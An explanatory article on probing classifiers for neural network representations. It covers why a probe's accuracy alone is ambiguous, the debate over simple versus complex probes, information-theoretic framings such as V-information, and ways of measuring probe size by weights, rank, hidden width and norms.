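# Measuring probe complexity and the trade-off between accuracy and complexity

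## What is a probe, and why is its accuracy not enough?

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a neural network to test whether those vectors carry some property of the network's input. For a network that processes text, the property might be a word's part of speech or its grammatical role in the sentence. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy, the share of held-out examples it labels correctly. But a powerful probe can learn the property from its training examples with little help from the network. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the probe's complexity too, which is roughly how much it could learn unaided. They have counted its parameters, tested how well it memorises random labels and computed how many bits are needed to describe it, and some plot accuracy against complexity.

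### The network, the representation and the probe

A neural network for text is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every word, usually several hundred numbers long, from the vectors of the layer below. This vector is the word's representation at that layer. In a probing experiment, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, stores the representations from one layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. The network's weights stay fixed, so the representations are called "frozen". Alain and Bengio (2016) named such classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they attached them to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure.

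Part-of-speech labelling will serve as the running example. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "blind", which is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". The probe receives only the vector for "blind", not the sentence, so it can tell the two uses apart only if the network has put information about the neighbouring words into that vector.

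The simplest common choice is the linear probe:

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, a list of $d$ numbers, and $t$ is a tag such as VERB. The matrix $W$ has one row per tag and $d$ columns, so $Wh$ is a list with one score per tag. Many versions add a constant to each score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the correct tags. As Alain and Bengio point out, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

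An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer it is

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

$W_1$ turns the representation into a new list of numbers, whose length is the hidden width. The function $g$ is usually the ReLU, which replaces every negative number in that list with zero. $W_2$ then turns the result into tag scores. Without $g$, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear.

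Suppose a representation contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe cannot classify all four combinations correctly, because no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). An MLP probe with two hidden units can, because ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise.

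A probe family is the set of all probes that one architecture and its settings allow. For example, the one-hidden-layer MLPs of width 1,000 are a family, and so are the linear probes of rank 10 or less, which can read at most ten independent directions of the representation.

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

A probe may have low accuracy because the property is absent from the representation or because the probe is too weak to extract it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives an example of the second cause. It tested a probe that multiplies two linear readings of the representation together, on a task about agreement between tokens, in Pythia language models of several sizes. This probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, a score based on how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.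 Testing only linear probes would therefore have underestimated how much information about agreement those representations contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also stresses that even a successful probe gives only correlational evidence, since a network can carry information that it never uses.

High accuracy is harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe, given enough labelled examples, can learn any task from a lossless representation, meaning one that keeps everything about the input. If no two sentences ever give the same vector, then the vector for "blind" determines the sentence and the word's position in it, which together determine the tag, as far as anything does. So some function maps vectors to correct tags, and an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any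 function if the layer is wide enough. The same holds for any other property of the sentence, including properties that nobody would expect a language model to use. A perfect score from such a probe would show that the vector identifies the sentence, but little about how the network organises language.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT is lossless, meaning that it gives different sentences different vectors. They argue that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the premise for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and Llama. With standard random initialisation and any finite number of gradient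 steps, two different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model they tested. Their proof does not extend to BERT, whose vectors depend on the words to the right as well as those to the left, so for BERT the premise still rests on the counting argument.

Their second result is an algorithm that recovers the text. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token exactly from the vectors in one layer of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It runs the network itself on candidate tokens until one reproduces the stored vector, and it needs the vectors at every position. A probe does not run the network, sees only one vector (or a pair), and learns from a limited number of labelled examples. The result is therefore good evidence that the vectors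 contain the information, but weak evidence that a probe of ordinary size could extract it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same inversion problem, likewise states that a single correct answer exists and that the hard part is computing it efficiently.

Alain and Bengio had also found a gap between the presence of information and its ease of use. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet when they trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 at the last block. The deeper layers had no new information but held it in a form that a linear classifier could use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file.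 The dump contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

A probe's accuracy depends on both the form of the information and the strength of the probe, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the two. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is at least encoded fairly directly, which is one reason linear probes remain so common. Pimentel and colleagues reject this preference for linear probes, arguing from mutual information that bigger probes are better.

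### What probers compare, and on which tasks

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8. Nobody can tell whether that is high without a comparison, so experimenters run the same probe on several representations, some of which contain very little information. Seven representations recur in the work on probe complexity. In the table, a word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text.

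| Representation | What vector it gives a word |
|---|---|
| One-hot | One vector per word type, which identifies the word and nothing more |
| Random | One vector per word type, with entries drawn at random |
| fastText | One vector per word type, learned from large amounts of text |
| ELMo | A vector for each token, from two recurrent layers that run over the sentence in both directions |
| BERT | A vector for each token, from a transformer in which each word's vector can draw on the whole sentence |
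| RoBERTa | As BERT, with a revised training procedure |
| ALBERT | As BERT, with the same weights reused across layers to save parameters |

For the one-hot entry, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, gave each word type a vector that starts out random and changes as the probe trains, while they kept all the other representations fixed. This is equivalent to passing a learned matrix a textbook one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Part of the learning therefore takes place outside the probe's own $W$.

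Simple baselines do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers of ELMo with a control that had ELMo's word-level input vectors but an untrained recurrent network on top, so that nothing in it had learned to use context. Their part-of-speech accuracies, in per cent, on English newspaper text with 45 tags were:

| Representation | Linear probe | MLP probe, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
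| Untrained network on ELMo's input vectors | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 97.0 |

With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer leads the untrained network by 0.9 points. With the MLP probe, the lead is only 0.2 points, and the untrained network scores slightly higher than ELMo's second layer. These differences could be noise, but they show that accuracy barely separates the representations on this task, and that the choice of probe has a large effect on the small differences that remain. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity as well as on the representation. To address this, they introduced the control task, which assigns random labels to words so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

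A respectable score doesn't require a probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues built a lookup table that gives each word the tag it most often had in the training data, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. Without a neural network, it reached 86% accuracy on English part-of-speech labelling, and between 72% (Marathi) and 87% (Finnish) in the other four languages they tried. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can get most labels right just by recognising the word.

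Dependency arc labelling is more demanding. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root is attached to another word, its head, by an arc with a grammatical label. The probe receives the vectors of the two words on an arc and must predict the label. "Love" is a noun in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", but it is the subject in the first and the direct object in the second. The lookup method, applied to pairs of words, is 68% accurate in English and 58% in Turkish.

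In both of these tasks, the probe is given the word or arc to classify. In dependency parsing, it must instead find the head of every word in the sentence, and its score is the share of words whose head is right (the unlabelled attachment score). *Pareto Probing* used a small parser that puts each word's vector through two MLPs, one for the word as a head and one for the word as a dependent, and scores every possible pairing. Hewitt and Liang's dependency edge prediction task also requires the probe to find each word's head, but it leaves out the root.

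Most measurements of probe complexity concern ELMo, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which date from 2018 and 2019. Probing research has since extended to newer models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers 25 of them, from Pythia-14m to Qwen3-14B. It reports that probes for grammaticality succeeded on 13.4% of 67 test sets in Pythia-14m and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and that model size was the best predictor of success. Complexity measures have been compared much less often on these newer models, so the findings from 2019 and 2020 may not carry over unchanged.

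### Two distinctions between measures of complexity

"Complexity" can mean several different things. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues draw two distinctions among these meanings, and they end by asking anyone who proposes a measure to say which meaning it captures.

Some complexity measures describe a probe family, and others describe a single trained probe. Hidden width is a property of the family, and the researcher knows it before training. The nuclear norm of $W$, which measures the overall size of the matrix, is a property of one trained probe, and two probes from the same family can have very different norms if their training differed.

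The other concerns capacity and bias. Capacity is the set of labellings that a probe can produce with some setting of its weights. Bias, in this sense, is which of the possible settings training favours. If a researcher builds $W$ as the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 10, the rank of $W$ cannot exceed 10, so this limits capacity. If the researcher instead adds a nuclear norm penalty to the training objective, every $W$ is still possible, but training tends to end at one with a smaller nuclear norm. This changes the bias but not the capacity.

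Some measures depend on both the probe family and how the probe is trained. Testing how many random labels a probe can memorise is meant to measure the capacity of its family, but it requires training a probe. If the probe fails to memorise the labels, the family may be too small, or the optimiser may have stopped before reaching a solution that exists. The measured figure is therefore a lower bound on capacity, and it changes with settings such as dropout and training time.

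The same probe can count as complex or simple, depending on whether we measure its family or the trained probe. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units can represent very intricate functions, so any measure of its family's complexity will be high. If it is trained on an easy task with strong regularisation, though, it may learn something close to a linear map, and a measure of the trained probe's complexity can then be low.

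## Why should a simpler probe be preferred?

Measuring a probe's complexity is useful only if complexity affects what the probe's accuracy means, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Some use only simple probes to learn which properties are easy to read from a representation, while others train the most accurate probe they can to learn how much information the representation contains.

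### Probing for what is easy to extract

Alain and Bengio justified linear probes by pointing out that the last layer of a classifier network is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to turn the input into something a linear classifier can use. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how far this has gone. But the training objective acts directly only on the last layer, and Alain and Bengio describe any linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Some of it appears even without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, their linear probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% when the probes read features from layers whose weights were still random. A linear probe's success therefore shows that a property is easy to read at that layer, but not that training made it so.

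Restricting the probe can also express a specific hypothesis. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether the geometry of a representation contains the whole parse tree of a sentence. The probe is a single matrix $B$, and its estimate of the distance between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree is

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Distance here means the number of arcs on the path between two words. In "greed can blind love", both "greed" and "love" attach to "blind", so they are two arcs apart. A second matrix should make the squared length of each word's transformed vector equal the word's depth in the tree. Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. A matrix can only stretch, rotate or discard directions, so the original vectors must already have contained the tree distances in roughly this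 form. A parser with hidden layers could have computed some of the structure itself.

### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues define the goal differently. They take probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a word's tag. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average number still needed once the vector is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, because it depends on the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$ of the tags given each vector. A probe provides an approximation, $q(t \mid r)$. Its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the correct tag, is too high by exactly the mismatch between the two distributions:

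$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid r) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid r))\big]$$

The mismatch term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, which gives

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe therefore yields a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy yields the tightest one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe is accurate because the representation encodes linguistic structure or because the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the two are the same under their definition.

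For English part-of-speech labelling with 16 tags, they estimated $H(T)$ at 3.61 bits. They then trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings on vectors from a multilingual version of BERT and kept the one with the best validation score. Its cross-entropy on test data was 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least about 3.38 of the 3.61 bits. The bound applies to the average over all text, so the cross-entropy has to be measured on held-out data. A larger probe is therefore better only as long as it still generalises, and memorising its training words doesn't help.

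The argument has a consequence that its proponents accept. If BERT gives different sentences different vectors, some function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ recovers the sentence $S$ from the vectors. By the data-processing inequality, neither step can add information:

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues write that looking for syntax in such vectors is "nonsensical" under their definition, since the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would measure how much information a word's context gives about its tag, which is a fact about language and the same for every lossless network.

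Their own measurements did not match this. BERT's estimate was higher than the estimate for fastText's fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The true difference cannot be negative if, as they assume, BERT's vector also identifies the word. They attribute the negative results to limited training data, which left the BERT probes further from the true distribution than the fastText probes. So even the estimate from the best of 50 probes partly reflected how hard the information was to extract. They end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction and mention one possible existing attempt.

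### Information that a chosen probe family can use

That attempt came from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Real readers have limits, so Xu and colleagues make the set of prediction methods available to the reader part of the definition. In probing, this set, $\mathcal{V}$, is the probe family. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest expected cross-entropy that probes in the family can reach or approach:

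$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big]$$

The $\mathcal{V}$-information is the amount by which access to the representation lowers this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the probe receives no representation. The family $\mathcal{V}$ must also allow a probe to ignore its input, which a linear probe with an added constant can do by setting $W$ to zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the shortfall of the best linear probe is part of the quantity being measured, whereas Pimentel and colleagues treated it as an estimation error.

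Processing cannot increase mutual information, because a reader of the raw input could always do the same processing first. A reader restricted to $\mathcal{V}$ may be unable to do so. Suppose the two numbers $a$ and $b$ from the previous section are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on $(a, b)$ can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information is 0 bits. If the next layer of the network computes the property and stores it as a single number, the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

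The theory also gives a statistical reason to prefer simple families. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating $\mathcal{V}$-information from a sample. One term of the bound shrinks as the sample grows, and another depends on the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. For the same amount of data, the bound is therefore tighter for a simple family. But if the family is too simple to capture the relationship, the estimate will be small even though it is precise. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses $\mathcal{V}$-information, in bits, as a common scale for comparing how much information an observer can use.

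Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, brought $\mathcal{V}$-information to probing and extended it to handle baselines. Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the representation's score. That goes wrong if the two carry different parts of the answer. Imagine a representation that contains the tags only of words whose spelling leaves the tag open, such as "blind". Few words are ambiguous, so this representation would score below a plain word vector, and the subtraction would make it look uninformative. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the representation $R$ and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates

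$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

so a representation loses nothing for lacking what the baseline already provides.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes with a constant and took each network's own input layer as the baseline. For ELMo, the results in bits on two of their five tasks were:

| Task | Method | First layer | Second layer |
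|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | Subtract the baseline | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, 17 tags | Condition on the baseline | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | Subtract the baseline | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Dependency labels | Condition on the baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Much of the second layer's apparent deficit in part-of-speech information came from losing word identity. The pattern was similar in RoBERTa, where part-of-speech information faded in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditioning showed that the part the input layer could not supply persisted to much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

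Hewitt and colleagues reply to the mutual-information argument. A function that assigns every sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with the tags as BERT, but it is clearly a less useful representation. They conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treat the choice of probe family $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, as it was with the structural probe, and deliberately make no claim about which family is correct. $\mathcal{V}$-information therefore gives a precise meaning to a simple probe's score, but the researcher must still justify the choice of family on other grounds.

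Two members of the 2020 team, Pimentel and Cotterell, later revised their position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They note that mutual information assumes the true distribution is known, and write that with unlimited data and computing power there would be no point in using a pre-trained network. They instead measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. This quantity can rise with processing, and it can be negative if the vectors mislead the learner. Under some technical conditions, as the number of examples grows, it approaches the mutual information if the learner's family of models contains the true distribution, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information otherwise.

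### Networks need not store information linearly

Researchers who choose a linear family assume that the network stores the property in a form that a linear probe can read. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, object that most intermediate representations only have to be readable by the next layer. In a recurrent language model, for example, the layer above the word embeddings combines each embedding with a vector that summarises the earlier words. If the embedding stores the tag in a form that can be read only together with that vector, a probe that receives the embedding alone will fail, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the embedding has no information about the tag.

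Saphra and Lopez also objected to complex probes. They argued that such probes do not strictly measure information, because the result depends on the probe's architecture, and that they reveal little about the structure of the representation. They instead trained a separate tagger and compared its layers with the corresponding layers of the language model using SVCCA, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in two sets of vectors. As the language model trained and improved, the results of a probe with one hidden layer stayed fairly stable, while the SVCCA scores changed clearly. But SVCCA scores also need a reference point, because two language models that differed only in their random starting weights reached a correlation of at most about 0.64.

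How much the objection matters depends on how networks represent information, and the evidence is mixed. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry* (2021) reports that various lexical and syntactic properties lie in low-dimensional linear subspaces. Its probes were limited in rank but otherwise expressive, so the result shows that a few directions hold the information, but not that a linear classifier can read it from them. By contrast, Lee and Kondor found that a probe that multiplied two linear readings did far better than a linear one on agreement in the Pythia models.

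### What success with a flexible probe shows

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can try a more flexible one, but its success is weaker evidence that the network represents the property directly, because the probe could have computed the property itself. For example, if a linear probe succeeds on 90% of the layers that represent a property directly and on 10% of the layers from which the property could only be computed, a success multiplies the odds of direct representation by nine. If an MLP probe succeeds on 96% of the first group and 80% of the second, its success multiplies the odds by only 1.2. However, a well-trained MLP's failure is better evidence than a linear probe's that the information is missing altogether.

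Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, shows both effects. Researchers first tried to recover whether each square was empty, black or white, and succeeded with non-linear probes but not with linear ones. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "empty", "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A piece is black if exactly one of "this piece is mine" and "it is white's turn" is true, which is the same pattern as $a$ and $b$ above. The non-linear probes could work out the colour from those two facts, so their success gave a misleading picture of how the network stored the board. The linear probes' failure was also misleading, because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels.

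*Understanding AI from the Inside* also distinguishes between a property being computable from a representation and being encoded in it. As a warning, it cites a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model the researcher chooses. The survey adds that a highly non-linear probe may construct a property out of random noise, and suggests that small test sets explain this. An untrained network still transmits its input, so a strong probe on its vectors can succeed by recovering information about that input. Noise unrelated to the input has no such information, so any probe would do no better than guessing on enough fresh data.

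The survey recommends using simple probes where possible and adding complexity only when it is justified. It also suggests comparing the results with those of probes trained on random representations, and considering description length, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the probe's help. If only an MLP probe succeeds, researchers should validate the result before interpreting it. This advice suits studies of how a network represents something. When auditing for leaked personal data, which the survey also counts as a proper use of probing, the strongest available probe is the better choice, because someone misusing the vectors would not limit themselves to linear methods.

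### Accuracy or simplicity alone

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only objective. If researchers optimise accuracy alone, perfect probes would be equally accurate on every lossless representation. With real probes, researchers would be doing ordinary tagger building, and one representation may beat another because its probe is a better classifier.

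Optimising simplicity alone gives no useful comparison between representations. The simplest linear probe has $W = 0$, so it ignores the vector and makes the same prediction for every word. This probe is equally simple on BERT and on random vectors. A less extreme approach is to compare the accuracy of a very simple probe on each representation. On the usual labelling tasks, one-hot vectors then tend to score highest, because they identify the word directly and the word usually determines the tag.

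Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy together with complexity, over a range of probes. Results from a single probe can be misleading because, in Hewitt and Liang's comparison, how far ELMo outperformed an untrained network depended on which probe was used.

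## How is a probe's size measured?

The most direct measures of a probe's complexity describe its size and come from its architecture or trained weights. They include the number of weights, the rank of the weight matrix, the width of the hidden layer, the norm of the weights and the number of input dimensions the probe uses. Of two probes, the one that is larger by one measure is often smaller by another.

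### Number of weights

Each vector from the base version of BERT contains 768 numbers, and the Universal Dependencies treebanks, a collection of parsed text in many languages, use 17 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe for this task needs one weight for every pairing of a tag with an input number, which makes 17 × 768 = 13,056. (The counts here leave out the constants that many probes add to their scores.)

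To limit a linear probe to rank $r$ or less, a researcher builds $W$ as the product of a 17 × $r$ matrix and an $r$ × 768 matrix, which together have $r(768 + 17)$ weights. An MLP with $r$ hidden units has two weight matrices of the same shapes, so it has the same number of weights.

| Probe | Weights |
|---|---|
| Linear, rank 2 or less | 1,570 |
| Linear, rank 10 or less | 7,850 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 7,850 |
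| Linear, unrestricted | 13,056 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 785,000 |

The 10-unit MLP and the rank-10 linear probe both have 7,850 weights and differ only in the MLP's ReLU, but the MLP can compute functions that the linear probe cannot. On a given dataset, the MLP can also copy any rank-10 linear probe. If each hidden unit adds a large enough constant, its value stays positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output constants can cancel the shift. An MLP with only two hidden units, and so 1,570 weights, can detect that exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, which even the unrestricted linear probe cannot do with eight times as many weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a small MLP also memorised random labels considerably better than a rank-10 linear probe. However, the unrestricted linear probe can vary all 17 scores independently, whereas the 10-unit MLP has to compute its scores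 from ten hidden numbers. Neither of these two families contains the other, so comparing their weight counts doesn't show which is more complex.

Some weights are redundant. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of $W$ changes all 17 scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change, so 768 of the 13,056 weights are unnecessary. Writing $W$ as a product of two matrices can add far more redundant weights. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo vectors of 1,024 numbers and 45 tags, and their default setting for linear probes was nominally rank 1,000. Two matrices with that inner dimension have 1,069,000 weights in total, but their product is a 45 × 1,024 matrix, which 46,080 weights can specify completely.

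The count also depends on the length of the representation. With the same 17 tags, a linear probe on ELMo has a third more weights than one on BERT-base because ELMo's vectors are longer. The count can also leave out weights outside the probe that are trained on the labels. The one-hot vectors in *Pareto Probing* change during training, so a vocabulary of 20,000 words with 768 numbers each would add about 15 million trainable weights to the 13,056 in the linear probe itself.

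### Rank

We can write the matrix $W$ of a linear probe as a sum of simple pieces, known as its singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For each piece, the probe takes the dot product of the representation with $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result times $u_i$ to the tag scores. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

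Rank is hard to minimize directly. It changes in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. *Fixed Point and Bregman Iterative Methods for Matrix Rank Minimization* (2009) explains that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore choose a maximum rank, build $W$ as the product of two thin matrices, train the probe and repeat this for other ranks. The rank of a probe trained without such a limit is not very informative. Training almost never makes a singular value exactly zero, and rank counts every nonzero singular value. A matrix with singular values 5, 3 and 0.001 has rank 3 even though its third direction has practically no effect.

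The number of labels limits the rank of $W$. With 17 tags, $W$ has 17 rows, so its rank cannot exceed 17. The effective limit is 16, because we can subtract one row from all the rows, leaving a row of zeros, without changing the softmax's predictions. A yes/no property needs only one row, so every linear probe for it has rank 1 (or 0, if it ignores the representation), and we cannot use rank to distinguish between them.

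A low rank limits how the words may be arranged, not how many labels the probe can tell apart. For example, if the rows for the 17 tags point in 17 evenly spaced directions in a plane, the probe has rank 2, and each tag has the highest score in its own sector. This probe succeeds only if words with different tags fall in different sectors of the plane.

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts distances between words, not labels, so only the length of the representation limits its rank. They built a tree for each sentence by linking its words with the smallest total predicted distance, and counted the share of links that matched the correct parse, ignoring direction. Without a further limit on the rank, this share was 77.0% for ELMo's first layer, 79.8% for layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% for layer 15 of BERT-large. An untrained recurrent network on ELMo's input vectors reached 59.8%.

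Hewitt and Manning then reduced the number of rows $k$ in the matrix $B$, which caps its rank at $k$. Parsing accuracy stopped improving once $k$ passed 64 or 128. For a representation of 1,024 numbers, 64 rows need 65,536 weights, compared with more than a million for the square matrix. All three models needed about the same rank, even though BERT-base has shorter vectors than the other two, and Hewitt and Manning did not explain why. They interpret a larger $k$ both as a more expressive probe and as a larger share of the representation devoted to syntax. Pimentel and colleagues object that the comparison across ranks left out important baselines, the simplest being one-hot vectors. Without them, it is unclear whether accuracy levels off because of how the networks store syntax or would do so with any vectors that identify the words.

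Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tried to separate the number of directions a probe reads from what it does with them. They projected each vector down to $d$ dimensions with a learned matrix, fed the result to an MLP, and looked for the smallest $d$ whose accuracy came within 5 points of the best. Across the layers of ELMo and BERT, the results were:

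| Task | Smallest sufficient $d$ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 4 to 10 |
| Dependency labels | 3 to 6 |
| Dependency edges | 11 to 21 |

These numbers depend on the probe's design and the chosen tolerance. The MLP's hidden layer was always the same size as its input, so lowering $d$ also narrowed the hidden layer and changed two kinds of complexity at once. A tolerance of 5 points is wide for part-of-speech labelling, where Hewitt and Liang's trained and untrained networks differed by less than one point with a linear probe. On ELMo's first layer, Hernandez and Andreas's linear probe scored 94% at rank 5 and 97% with no rank limit, while Hewitt and Liang's scored 97.0% at rank 10 and 97.2% with no limit. A researcher who required accuracy close to the best would therefore report a rank nearer 10 than 5.

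Hernandez and Andreas also replaced the MLP with a linear classifier at the same ranks. The two classifiers predicted part of speech about equally well from a few directions in ELMo's first layer (94% for the linear classifier, 93% for the MLP). For dependency edges in ELMo's second layer, the linear classifier scored 72% and the MLP 79%, both at rank 21, so some of that information was in a non-linear form. The rank a probe needs therefore depends partly on the classifier that comes after the projection.

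### Hidden width

Hewitt and Liang gave their MLP probes 1,000 hidden units by default and tried widths of 2, 4, 10 and 45 for part-of-speech labelling. The narrow MLP they selected scored 97.2%, compared with 97.3% for the default, though they give its width as 10 in one place and 45 in another. For dependency edges, narrowing a probe with two hidden layers to 50 units per layer lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. They concluded that the usual widths of several hundred or 1,000 units are far larger than these tasks need.

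An MLP with ten hidden units can use at most ten directions of the representation, like a rank-10 linear probe, and its output can bend only along ten boundaries, one for each ReLU. A researcher could keep the first limit but loosen the second by building the first matrix of a 1,000-unit MLP as the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 768 matrix. This probe could compute a much more complex function of the ten directions. For BERT-base and 17 tags, it would have 34,680 weights. Hewitt and Liang considered limiting the rank this way but changed the width instead, since they had to choose a width anyway.

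Width also leaves out depth. Adding a second hidden layer of ten units to the 10-unit MLP keeps the width the same and increases the number of weights from 7,850 to 7,950, but it lets the probe apply a second ReLU to combinations of the first ReLU's outputs. Pimentel and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers from zero to five along with the width, so the width alone would not have identified a probe's family in their experiments.

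### Norms

The most common way to keep a trained probe's weights small is weight decay, which adds the sum of all squared weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the training loss. For a linear probe, this sum is the squared Frobenius norm of $W$, and it also equals the sum of the squared singular values:

$$\lVert W \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values themselves, without squaring. Pimentel and colleagues trained linear probes to minimise

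$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*, \qquad \lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct tags high probability. As $\lambda$ rises, training produces a probe with a smaller nuclear norm but a worse fit.

Weight decay and the nuclear norm penalty treat small singular values differently. Weight decay penalizes $\sigma^2$, whose slope, $2\sigma$, approaches zero as $\sigma$ does, so it shrinks a weak direction without removing it. The nuclear norm penalizes $\sigma$, whose slope is always 1, so it removes directions that contribute too little. Researchers therefore use the nuclear norm as a substitute for rank.

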